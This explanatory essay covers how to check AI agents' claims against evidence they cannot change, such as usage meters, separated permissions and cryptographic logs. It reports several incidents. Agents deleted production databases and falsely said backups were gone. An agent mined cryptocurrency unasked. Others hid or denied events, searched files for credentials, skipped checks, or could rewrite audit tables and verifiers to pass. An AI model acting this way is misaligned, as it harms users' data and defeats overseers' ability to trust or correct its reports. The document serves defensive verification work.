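Even if the new table has 10,000 rows, their contents may be wrong. A keyed comparison can check this by matching each row in one table with the row in the other that has the same key, such as a customer number.

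AWS offers this check in its Database Migration Service, which copies data between databases. The check classifies each failure as a row missing from the new table, missing from the old one, or different between the two, and lists the mismatched values. If an agent had added 600 blank rows to reach 10,000, the comparison would show 600 customers missing from the new table and 600 rows that weren't in the old one.

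Some mismatches are harmless. In a sample failure from the documentation, the two values are 0.110106036 and 0.110106044, a difference that may only reflect how the databases store decimals. The company should decide in advance which differences matter.

The service cannot check a table that has no primary key (the column or columns that identify each row) or compare a record that keeps changing. AWS also warns that the tables may differ because another application has written to one of them. The company could stop other changes during the check, or use a mode that retries mismatched rows before reporting them.

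The service writes its list of failures to a table in the new database. In the example, the agent can write to that database, so the company should also check the totals in the AWS console.

For a large table, the company can compare checksums instead of every field. A checksum is a short value calculated from data, like the hashes in Git. One checksum for the whole table would show that there was a difference but not where. With one for every 1,000 rows, a mismatch would narrow the search to those 1,000 rows. AWS similarly splits large tables into groups of neighbouring rows and compares the groups.

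The rows in both tables must be in the same order and format, or identical records will produce different checksums. The company should also use a cryptographic hash, because simpler checksums reliably detect only accidental changes.

### How providers meter usage

A usage meter is a record the provider keeps, for billing, of how much of a service a customer has used. AWS Cost and Usage Reports have a line for each combination of product, type of usage and operation. Customers can break the reports down by hour, day or month, and by individual resource, such as one machine.

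Companies that sell access to language models count tokens. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* reports tokens by the minute, hour or day and can separate them by API key, the credential a program uses to call the model. OpenAI's *Usage* offers the same three intervals and can filter by key.

The provider's computers measure usage. A customer's credentials let an agent use the service and perhaps read the meter, but not edit it. The agent can therefore normally change the reading only by using more or less of the service. For example, it could add machine-hours but not erase those already recorded. Anthropic requires a separate administrator key even to read the usage data.

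The customer's own copy of the data is less secure. AWS delivers its report files to customer-owned storage, so an agent with write access there could alter them. Google cannot restore exported billing records after a customer deletes them, according to Google Cloud's *Understand the Cloud Billing data tables in BigQuery*. Google also provides a dataset it describes as immutable, but it is still in preview and keeps data for only two years.

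### Delays, corrections and missing usage

Anthropic's usage data typically appear within five minutes. AWS updates its reports at least once a day, but its services supply their data at different times. Google Cloud does not guarantee how soon data will arrive. *GCP Billing Delay* (2026), an incident report from the software company Harness, quotes a Google notice about a delay that customers reported on 14 January 2026 and Google resolved on 18 January. A company that checked its agent's work against billing data during those four days might have wrongly concluded that a job had not run.

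The first billing figures may also change. AWS treats the charges in its reports as estimates until it issues the monthly invoice. According to AWS's *Viewing your finalized report*, a line item is final once it has an invoice number, but later refunds, credits or support fees can still change the report. Google Cloud's *Structure of Standard data export* lists adjustments and rounding errors as separate types of cost.

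The final bill is often too coarse to check one task. AWS's *Knowing the differences between Billing and Cost Explorer data* explains that billing data are monthly and do not identify individual resources, while Cost Explorer can show each resource's hourly use. The invoice determines what the customer owes, but the hourly data are more useful for checking an overnight job.

A charge of zero does not mean that nobody used the service. Microsoft's *Understand Cost Management data* says that cost data for Azure, its cloud service, exclude free-tier resources and free or prepaid credits. Anthropic's cost data omit its Priority Tier, which has a separate billing model, but its usage data include it. In *The issue where the token usage fees for GPT-4.1 Mini*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user was charged $0 for a day on which they had made calls. Another user suggested that the calls might have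 been covered by the free daily tokens OpenAI gives some customers who share their data.

A company can separate one job's charges from everything else on an account by attaching a tag, such as "customer-job", to the machines the job uses. AWS's *Activate cost allocation tags associated with the solution* says that only an organisation's management account can activate a tag for billing, and that activation can take up to 24 hours. AWS's *Backfill cost allocation tags* describes how to activate a tag retroactively for up to twelve months, but this recovers data only for periods when the resource already had the tag, so it cannot isolate a job that ran on untagged machines.

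Other providers have similar gaps. Azure does not support tags in usage data for some resource types. On Google Cloud, a machine that has existed for less than an hour may appear without its tag.

### Checking the computing job

The agent reported 48 machine-hours, which should have cost $96 at an assumed $2 an hour. The provider's record shows only 11 machine-hours, or $22.

Before rejecting the agent's claim, the company needs to rule out missing tags. If the job ran in full but some machines had no tag, a report filtered by tag could show 11 machine-hours instead of the actual 48. The filter can also hide part of a failed job. Suppose one machine ran for six hours and the other seven crashed after about 43 minutes, for a total of 11 machine-hours. If those seven had no tags, the filtered report would show only 6. The company should therefore look at all usage on the account, or give the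 agent a separate account for the job.

If the job ran from 22:00 to 04:00, a daily report would split its usage across two dates, with 16 machine-hours on the first and 32 on the second. The company would have to add the two figures or use hourly data.

The check also has to wait for the usage data to arrive. One way to tell whether it has arrived is to run a small machine of the same type for an hour after the job ends. Once that machine appears in the record, the earlier usage has probably arrived too.

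Machine-hours are better evidence here than dollars. A $74 credit would reduce the price of a complete job from $96 to $22 but would not change the hours.

Once the company has ruled out these explanations, a total of 11 machine-hours is enough to reject the claim that 8 machines ran for 6 hours. The calculation may still be finished, because the program may have needed less time than expected, but the agent's account of the work would be false either way.

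A bill of $96 would show only that somebody used $96 worth of machine time. The job could have crashed in its first minute and left all eight machines idle but switched on. Four machines running for 12 hours would also cost $96. The company has to inspect the output to find out whether the calculation finished.

### Why meters refute claims better than they confirm them

Completing a job normally requires a certain amount of usage, but a failed job can use just as much. A low reading is therefore much stronger evidence that a job wasn't completed than a normal reading is that it was.

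Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that agents claim success on 700 completed tasks and 240 failed ones. Suppose also that usage reaches the expected level in 99% of the completed tasks and 60% of the failed ones.

| Usage | Completed tasks | Failed tasks | Probability that the task is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the expected level | 693 | 144 | 82.8% |
| Too low | 7 | 96 | 6.8% |

A normal reading raises the probability from 74.5% by about 8 percentage points, while a low reading lowers it by about 68 points. These rates are invented, so the company would have to measure its own.

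A token meter can disprove some claims about reading. For a model to read a file, the text has to enter its prompt, and the provider counts those tokens. Suppose an agent reports that it read every file in a 600,000-token collection, but the meter shows only 90,000 input tokens for its API key. The claim is false if that total includes cached tokens and all subagents used the same key. This check might have caught some of the false claims of complete review that Smyth and colleagues found, but not those from agents that skipped only one or two files.

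A high token count is weak evidence that an agent finished its task, because the harness usually resends the earlier conversation with each call. If the prompt starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with each call, ten calls use 55,000 input tokens, even though the last prompt contains only 10,000. OpenAI's usage records include token totals and request counts, but not what the requests achieved.

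### Cryptocurrency mining that nobody requested

Meters and network records can also reveal activity that an agent's report leaves out. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes such a case during the training of ROME, an agent developed by a team affiliated with Alibaba. Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems, as well as traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

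The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several runs. They compared the times of the alerts with their training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent ran code. The agent had used some of the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection that could give an outside computer remote access to a server, though none of its tasks called for either.

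The headline of Axios' 2026 news report on the case, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, suggests a deliberate escape, but *Let It Flow* describes the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning.

The firewall alerts revealed the problem, but the researchers needed the agent's logs to trace it to the agent. A bill might not have revealed the mining, because the team had already allocated the processors to training, and a rented machine usually costs the same per hour whether it trains a model or mines cryptocurrency. The mining still raised the team's costs by taking capacity away from training.

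### Comparing the sources

The table compares the main state sources a company might use. The delays are typical ones, and some vary by provider.

| Source | Who writes it | Delay | Detail | A claim it can refute | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote repository | The hosting server, from what people push | Seconds | Every file and commit | "The fix is on the main branch" | Whether the fix works |
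| Live service | The service | Until the update reaches every copy | Current state | "The new version is running" | Who made the change |
| Row count | The database | Almost none | One total | "All 10,000 records arrived" | Whether the contents are correct |
| Keyed comparison | A program the company runs | Depends on the size of the tables | Every row and field | "The copy is exact" | Whether the original records were correct |
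| Event counter | The program that handles the events | Seconds to minutes | A total for each type of event | "I inserted 10,000 rows" | Whether some were repeats or came from others |
| Model provider's usage record | The model provider | About 5 minutes at Anthropic | Tokens per minute for each API key | "I read every file" | Whether the model used what it read |
| Cloud usage report | The cloud provider | Up to a day at AWS, no guarantee at Google | Hourly use of each resource | "8 machines ran for 6 hours" | Whether the machines did useful work |
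| Invoice | The provider | After the end of the month | Monthly totals at AWS | A claim of more paid use than the whole month's total | Which task used the resources |
| Firewall log | The network operator | Usually short | Connections and their times | "I contacted no outside systems" | The purpose of a connection |

### The provider's interest in the reading

A customer's agent cannot normally change the provider's meter, but the provider can, and it earns more when the reading is higher. Token counts are especially hard for customers to check. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) points out that most major providers charge for the tokens a model generates while reasoning but show customers only a summary of that reasoning. In one example, a single call used 2,624 hidden tokens.

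*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes two ways a provider could inflate a customer's bill. It could report tokens the model never produced, or instruct the model to reason for longer than necessary. In the second case the count would be accurate, but the customer would still pay too much. These possibilities are not evidence that any provider inflates its bills.

A provider that bills by usage would lose money by understating it, so a company that uses the provider's meter to check an agent has less reason to doubt a low reading, such as 11 machine-hours, than a high one, such as 48. If the provider exaggerated usage, an unfinished job could look complete.

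A customer can also check the bill's total against their own records. For a language model, they can count the tokens in every prompt and reply that the harness saved. This count is only an estimate, because the provider may add instructions to the prompt and hide the reasoning, but it should still reveal a very large discrepancy in the tokens the customer can see.

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical method that an outside auditor with access to the model can use to detect a provider that misreports its token counts. The method needed only about 70 queries to do this reliably. But in *Token Inflation* (2026), Hoque, Zhang and colleagues tested three published auditing methods, one of them statistical, and found that a dishonest provider could defeat all three. They attribute this to the provider's control over the evidence these audits use, and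 recommend using evidence it doesn't control, such as the results of a third party running the model again.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correct total can hide an error when a service uses a broker to pass calls to a model provider. If an agent makes two calls that cost $1 each, the broker could list the first call twice and leave out the second. The total of $2 would be right, and every receipt on the bill would be genuine.

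The TokenProv system requires exactly one receipt for each call the provider accepted. This is essentially a keyed comparison that matches records by call identifier instead of customer number. Each retry gets a new identifier, so a real second attempt does not look like a duplicate charge. The auditor can detect a call that the broker left out only if someone else kept a record of it and gave that record to the auditor.

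A company could apply the same rule by matching each model call in the harness's transcript to an entry in the provider's records. With Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage reports, it can only reconcile totals, because the reports group calls into periods of at least a minute.

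## How broad permissions let an agent change the evidence

Most of the evidence in the example is easier for the agent to reach than the provider's usage meter. The agent needs write access to the database, the repository and the cloud account to do its jobs, and the company keeps its records of those jobs in the same places. Suppose the database has an audit table that lists every inserted, changed or deleted row, with the time and the account responsible. If the agent's database account can write to every table, the agent can write to the audit table too.

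### What a credential can reach

An agent can alter or delete a record if its credentials give it write access to that record. If they let it change the settings of the program that keeps the record, it can change what gets recorded. For example, turning off logging for one table leaves the old entries intact but adds no new ones. If the agent can edit the verifier's script, the expected number or the address the script reads from, it can change the check, as it does when it edits a test. If it can access a stored password or a system that grants permissions, it can gain more credentials and the access they provide.

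An agent with access only to what its job requires can still generate accurate records of meaningless activity, such as a bill for eight idle machines. Restricting access to the records does not prevent this, because the agent needs permission to run machines to do the real job.

Any of these can happen by accident, during ordinary clean-up or in pursuit of a passing result. The examples in the table are invented.

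| Effect on the evidence | By accident | During clean-up | To get a passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering or deleting a record | A mistyped command empties the audit table | The agent deletes old logs to free up disk space | The agent adds 600 entries to the audit table |
| Changing what gets recorded | A restart with the wrong settings leaves logging off | The agent turns off logging that slows down the copy | The agent stops the database from logging failed inserts |
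| Changing the check | An edit to shared code changes how the script counts rows | The agent removes a test that looks out of date | The agent lowers the expected count to 9,400 |
| Gaining further credentials | A search for a settings file turns up an administrator's password | The agent merges two similar roles and ends up with the permissions of both | The agent uses the administrator's password to get past a failed check |
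| Causing a true record of meaningless activity | A crashed program leaves eight machines running | The agent deletes and reinserts every row to tidy their order, which raises the insertion counter | The agent keeps eight idle machines on for six hours |

The company has much the same problem in all three columns, because an audit table is equally useless whether the agent emptied it by mistake or to hide something.

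Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a safety feature of its coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent might be overeager, make an honest mistake, follow instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see the fourth in practice. Anthropic recommends blocking the action in all four cases.

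Some of the overeager behaviour in Anthropic's internal incident log would have put evidence at risk. One agent hit an authentication error and searched settings files for other access tokens instead of asking for permission. Another failed a preliminary check while trying to release software, then tried again with an option that skipped the check. Both actions look like ordinary problem-solving. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, models looking for a shortcut to the goal sometimes tried to gain higher privileges on their host system or probed the evaluation software for the answer.

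### Final files that hid what had happened

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent's final files and report leave out an event that a separate log recorded. In each of 90 trials, an agent processed data in a folder that also contained a planted program, which left a marker file if it ran. A monitor outside the agent's environment logged every file the agent created, changed, renamed or deleted.

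The planted program ran in 62 trials, and in 49 of those the agent finished without mentioning the security problem. Three reports denied that the program had run, including one from a trial in which the monitor recorded 19 runs. In 10 trials, the agent deleted or overwrote the marker, so someone who looked for it afterwards would have found no sign that the program had run. In another trial, the program never ran, but the agent saved its own report where the marker would have been, so someone who checked there could have wrongly concluded that it had.

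The study did not establish why agents removed the marker. One agent overwrote it with a summary of its task, possibly through carelessness. Whatever the reason, deleting the marker added an entry to the monitor's log and left the existing entries intact.

### Agents that reached live data and backups

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on the coding platform Replit when the platform's AI agent deleted the production database, which held the live data. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion happened during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems. The freeze was only an instruction. Lemkin had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but nothing in Replit enforced them. The app's development and production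 versions also shared one database, so the access the agent needed for its normal work also let it delete live data.

The agent then reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Lemkin could not restore it, but Lemkin recovered the data. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have had no way of knowing that the data could be restored. A user who trusted the agent's account might have given up on data that still existed.

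In April 2026, an agent did similar damage at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane wrote that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the production database and all the backups stored at the same level.

Railway, the company's cloud provider, gave its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the user's Railway account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. Users had 48 hours to undo such a deletion on Railway's website, but deletions requested directly through its programming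 interface took effect at once. The 48-hour safeguard therefore failed Anderson's requirement that the system invoke the protection every time.

The deletion also made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website. Anyone relying on that display would have concluded, as Crane did, that they were gone. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters and recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. The website's list was a poor record of whether backups existed, because deleting the original changed the list.

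The cause of a December 2025 interruption at Amazon's cloud division is disputed. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, AI tools there had the same permissions as the engineers operating them, and the engineer involved did not need the usual approval from a second person. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said the same problem could have occurred with any tool or a manual change. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Either explanation implies that the role allowed too much. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers might use to check an agent's work.

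*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) describes a less well-documented case. An agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the show's finished season.

### Tracing permissions to find usable evidence

A company can work out which evidence its agent could have changed in four steps:

1. List every record the verifier relies on, including its expected values, its settings and any copies it reads.
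2. For each record, list the accounts that can write to it, delete it or change how it is produced.
3. Follow every permission that leads to another permission.
4. Discard any source that the agent can reach.

In step 2, the company has to check what each account can do, not what the record is called. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied kept daily logs described as "append-only", meaning that programs should add entries but never change old ones. But the agents could modify any file in their workspaces, including those logs and their own operating instructions, and some had administrator rights.

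Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong, because an agent with permission to read can use it to gain permission to write. The PocketOS agent obtained a token that could delete a database just by reading a file. An agent can also take over an account by editing a program that runs under that account, or by granting itself the account's permissions.

The search can be written as a simple rule. Let A₀ be the set of accounts that the company gave the agent, and let T(A) be all the accounts that someone holding the accounts in A could take over. Then

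Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ ∪ T(Aₖ).

Each round adds the accounts that the agent could take over using those already in the set. The search ends when a round adds no accounts. The agent can reach a source if any account in the final set can write to it, to its settings or to the data it comes from.

In the customer-records example, A₀ contains the agent's database, repository and cloud accounts. Suppose the repository contains a workflow file that the continuous integration service runs using a storage account. The agent can edit the file, so A₁ also includes the storage account. If the storage account can't be used to take over any others, the search ends there.

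| Source | Who can write to it | Can the agent reach it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit table | The agent's database account | Yes, directly | Discard |
| Saved copy of the old customer table | The storage account | Yes, through the workflow file | Discard |
| Downloaded copy of the usage report | The storage account | Yes, through the workflow file | Discard |
| Provider's own usage record | The provider | No | Keep |
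| Sales department's customer list | The sales department | No | Keep |

The new customer table is not in the list because it is the work itself, which the agent has to change.

The company should not accept the audit table as confirmation that the agent copied 10,000 records, because the agent's account can write to the table. Even if the table lists exactly 10,000 insertions, the account could have added 600 of those entries without copying the records. A total of only 9,400 would still be a reason to doubt the agent's report.

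The provider's usage record is still good evidence against the claim of 48 machine-hours, but it contains no information about the customer records. The company has only the sales department's list to check those against, and that list may be out of date. It would be better to move the saved copy of the old table, before the job starts, to storage that the workflow's account cannot write to.

The company should repeat the search whenever permissions change, since an agent may change them itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Anthropic's safety feature blocked the attempt. An administrator can usually create new accounts and change where the provider delivers its reports, although the role would not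 have let anyone rewrite the provider's meter.

Tracing permissions also covers only the access people have granted, but an agent might exploit a security flaw to get more. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face on their own, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*.

### Separating the agent from the evidence

The most direct protection is to use separate accounts for doing the work, recording it and checking it. For the customer-records job, a company might divide the permissions like this:

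| Account | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Read the old table and write to the new one | Write to the audit table or edit the verifier |
| Audit program | Add entries to the audit table | Change customer records |
| Verifier | Read both customer tables, the audit table and the usage record | Write to any of them |
| Approver | Approve changes to the verifier | Approve a change that they proposed |

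With these permissions, the audit table would become usable evidence, because the agent could affect it only by working on the customer records. The separation fails if the agent can read the other accounts' passwords, so the company should keep those passwords off the agent's machine.

Replit introduced a similar separation after the 2025 deletion. According to Replit's current documentation, its agent cannot modify the production database and can read live data only through a replica, a read-only copy that may lag slightly behind. The agent can still affect production data indirectly. If it removes a column from the development database, publishing the app applies that change to the production database too, though Replit warns users about changes that could remove data and waits for their approval. The agent also writes the app's code, and the published app can write to the production database,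 so a faulty update could delete live records.

Giving the verifier read-only access prevents it from changing the evidence. If the verifier is another language model, it might repair a mismatch it was only supposed to report, or text in the agent's output might cause it to take some other action. With read-only access, it could still reach the wrong verdict, but it could not damage the records needed to correct the error.

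Credentials should also be narrow and short-lived. A token limited to one project would have kept the PocketOS agent from reaching everything in the account. A token that expires when the job ends lets the verifier read the final state without the agent changing it afterwards. Expiry doesn't protect the evidence during the job, because the agent can delete a log in a moment. Railway now offers a connection for AI tools that uses short-lived tokens and does not store them on the user's disk. It has also extended its 48-hour delay to every deletion, giving companies time to recover their data. Log storage that resists deletion would protect the records more directly.

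A second person should have to approve any change to the verifier's script, its expected values, the logging settings or the permissions that protect them. That person should not be the developer whose account the agent uses, or the agent might be able to approve its own change.

Requiring human approval works only if the approver reads the request. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use its coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic published the result to support an automated alternative to human approval.

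In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because a plan probably gives people more to disagree with. But they suggest that people pay more attention when requests are less frequent and cover larger decisions. So a company should reserve a second person's approval for the few changes that affect the evidence, instead of asking for approval of every command.

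The automated alternative, auto mode, uses a language model to block dangerous actions. It blocked 89% of the commands in the same experiment. Its default rules also prohibit the agent from disabling logs or editing its own permissions. In an earlier test, however, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. It also lets the agent edit files in the project folder without review, because users can inspect those edits through version control. Auto mode would therefore not protect a verifier's script in that folder.

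Blocking most of the tampering would still help. In the earlier calculation, the company accepted 126 failed tasks when the agent could rewrite half of the failed checks. If auto mode blocked 89% of those rewrites, the company would accept about 25 failed tasks, compared with 12 if separate accounts prevented every rewrite. This estimate assumes that auto mode catches tampering as often as it caught the commands in the experiment, which nobody has tested.

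### Do narrow permissions make agents less useful?

An agent with narrow permissions sometimes stops because it cannot do something its task requires. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since somebody has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Many users grant broader permissions for convenience. In June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules would have allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

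Interruptions also seem to slow developers down. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests than those who don't. People chose whether to use it, so some of the difference may be because more active developers adopted it sooner.

A company can protect the evidence by withholding only the few permissions that would let the agent change it, while giving the agent wide freedom on its own machine. An agent that copies customer records might need to install software, run commands nobody anticipated and try several approaches, but it does not need to write to the audit table. Most of the extra work comes before the job starts, so the agent should not have to stop more often. Even that work may not be worthwhile for a prototype that nobody depends on.

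Keeping records out of an agent's control is much harder when its task is to administer the logging system. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its logs to a new server and delete the old copies. The agent needs permission to redirect new entries and delete old ones, and the record of what it did is in the system it is changing. The same problem arises when an agent manages permissions, replaces backups or maintains the verifier's script.

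The company could have the agent write the new settings and a person review and apply them. It could also copy the old logs to an account that the agent cannot reach, then compare them with the logs on the new server. To check for interruptions during the move, a program under another account could send 1,000 numbered test events and look for gaps in the numbers that arrive. But all 1,000 could arrive even if the agent had removed the entries about its own actions. To detect that, the company would need a second log of the agent's actions, run by someone whose systems the agent has no permission to change.

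## Signed receipts and append-only logs

A second log, kept on systems the agent has no permission to change, is useful evidence only if the company can tell whether anyone else has changed the log. Cryptography can make an administrator's edit to an append-only log detectable, although it can't prevent the edit.

### A hash chain with three entries

In a hash chain, such as Git's commit history, each entry contains the hash of the one before it. Suppose the agent copies customer records in batches of 4,000, 3,000 and 2,400, and an audit program logs each batch. A toy hash for this log multiplies the previous entry's hash by 7, adds the number of records in the batch, and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

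| Entry | Records copied | Previous entry's hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 0 | 23 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 23 | 57 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 57 | 83 |

For the second entry, 7 × 23 + 3,000 = 3,161, which leaves a remainder of 57.

Now someone changes the second entry to 3,600, so that the total comes to 10,000. That entry's hash becomes 75, but the third entry still contains 57. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

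The toy hash has only 97 possible results, so it would be easy to cheat. For example, changing 3,000 to 3,097 leaves the hash at 57. Real logs often use SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same result.

### Why the latest hash must be somewhere else

Someone who controls the whole log can repair the mismatch by writing 75 into the third entry and recalculating its hash, which becomes 15. Every link then matches, and the log shows 10,000 copied records. The change is detectable only if the original final hash, 83, was also recorded where that person could not change it.

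Removing entries from the end is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain. A three-entry log that has lost its last entry looks like a log that always had two, so the verifier needs the number of entries as well as the latest hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain alone exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash.

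A saved hash protects only the entries that existed when someone saved it. If the company saves the hash at midnight and the job runs until 4:00, someone could still rewrite the entries from the last four hours.

In 1991, Haber and Stornetta proposed chaining hashes to date digital documents. A time-stamping service would link the hashes of everyone's documents in one list, so nobody could later insert a backdated document. They explain in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that the security of their scheme depends on the hash function and on "the reliable availability of certain hash values".

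### Signatures

A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. If the audit program signs the log's final hash, someone who changes the log without having the key cannot sign the changed log's final hash. They might still present an older, shorter version of the log with its genuine signature, so the company also needs to know which version is the latest.

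*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each organisation sign the records of its own agents' actions, but cautions that a signature does not prove that the actions happened.

### Merkle trees and public logs

Checking one entry in a hash chain can mean recalculating every entry after it. A Merkle tree makes this faster. A program hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. For a log with entries a, b, c and d,

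root = H( H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d)) ).

To prove that b is in the log, the operator supplies H(a) and the combined hash of c and d. The verifier hashes b, combines that hash with those two values, and compares the result with a root it already trusts. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For 10,000 entries, a proof contains 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes, the size Jing Zhang (2026) reports in *Right to History*.

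Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees to keep public logs of website certificates, which browsers use to check that they have reached the right site. Its standard, IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), lets anyone monitor the logs. A log operator issues signed timestamps for certificates, and anyone who has seen a timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the operator cannot supply that proof, this is evidence that the log is not working correctly. The operator can also prove that the current log contains everything in an earlier version.

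A dishonest operator might show one version of a log to the company and another to its auditor. Both versions would pass every internal check, so the company and auditor have to compare roots to detect the difference. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, hash chains and Merkle trees alone detected none of ten such forks, while comparison with a published root detected all ten.

### When the agent's own software signs

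*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes receipts that the agent's runtime, or harness, creates for tool calls. Each receipt contains the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, and the time. The model never has the secret key needed to make receipts, so it cannot make one for a call that did not happen. This is a good defence against a model that invents tool results, but whoever controls the runtime has the key and can make a receipt for anything. The design uses the same key to create and check receipts, so an outside auditor who could check them could also forge them.

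Some designs keep the signing key in a separate program from the agent. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a kernel, the trusted core of the system, holds the agent's key and signs on its behalf. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) handles signing outside the agent's process, in a proxy whose public interface has no function for signing the model's own prose. PunkGo, the system in *Right to History*, keeps a Merkle tree on the user's computer. But Zhang acknowledges that someone with full administrator access could stop PunkGo, change its stored data and rebuild the tree. An agent that gained such access could do the same.

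*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hash chain can detect false records written by the harness itself. The researchers added a chain to the harness aider, then made aider omit the model's reply from its record in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. They also kept a ledger outside the harness, which recorded aider's traffic with the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. Comparing the ledger with aider's record exposed the false record in all 28 runs.

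In a harder test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before any of the runs, then made one alteration in each of 66 records. The comparison found 64 of the alterations. In 84 unaltered records, it reported no invented or rewritten entries, but it found missing entries in 15. Those entries really were missing, because the harness, SWE-agent, rejects any reply in which the model makes several tool calls at once and saves neither the reply nor the rejection.

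Careful reading did not reliably reveal which records had been altered. In another set of records, one of the better models that examined them flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Dai and colleagues also had a language model audit the code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the runtime.

### When the receiving service signs

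Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should sign the receipt. The protocol, called Sello, has these steps:

1. The agent presents a signed authorization token, which contains its owner's public encryption key.
2. The service checks the token and carries out or refuses the request.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
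4. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, then signs it.
5. The service submits the receipt to a public log, which returns a proof of inclusion.
6. The owner searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks the proofs and signatures, and decrypts the contents.

The agent cannot forge a receipt because it never has the service's signing key. It also cannot substitute its own encryption key for the owner's, because that would invalidate the token's signature.

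In the customer-records example, suppose the database signs a receipt for a reply that reads "9,400 rows copied". If someone changes the reply in the agent's transcript to "10,000 rows copied", its hash will no longer match the receipt. But the receipt doesn't contain the reply, so a company that had only the receipt would know that the request succeeded but not how many rows the database copied.

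Sello assumes that an attacker may control the agent and all the infrastructure that runs it, but not the services' signing keys or the owner's decryption key. It also assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest.

The main obstacle is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero. Services have no incentive to issue signed receipts, though regulation or payment systems that require them might create one. In the meantime, a company could add receipts to its own database, as long as the agent cannot access the signing key.

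### Sending every change through one component

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, address the problem of actions that leave no record. In their design, a gateway approves or refuses each action, an effector carries it out, and a recorder seals an entry in the log. They prove that the log includes every lasting change within the system's boundary if three conditions hold:

- Only the effector has credentials that can make such changes.
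- Before each change, the effector sends an entry to the recorder and waits for a sealed acknowledgement.
- Nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key.

The agent in the example does not meet the first condition because it has its own database password, so it could insert or delete rows directly without creating a log entry. The company would have to take away the password and make the agent send its requests to the effector. This resembles Anderson's requirement that a system invoke its security check every time.

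Although every change has an earlier log entry, an entry doesn't prove that its change was made, because the effector could crash between the acknowledgement and the change. The log might list 10,000 insertions when the table has only 9,400 new rows, so the company would still have to read the table.

Rhodes and Kang also give an upper bound on the chance that someone can pass off a misleading record as valid. Leaving out the tiny chance of breaking the cryptography, the bound is

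ε(trace) + ε(dependencies) + ε(clock),

the chances that a change escapes the log, that an action depends on an unrecorded input, and that the recorder's clock runs backwards. If there is a 1% chance that a spare database password lets a change escape the log, the bound is at least 1%, however strong the signatures are.

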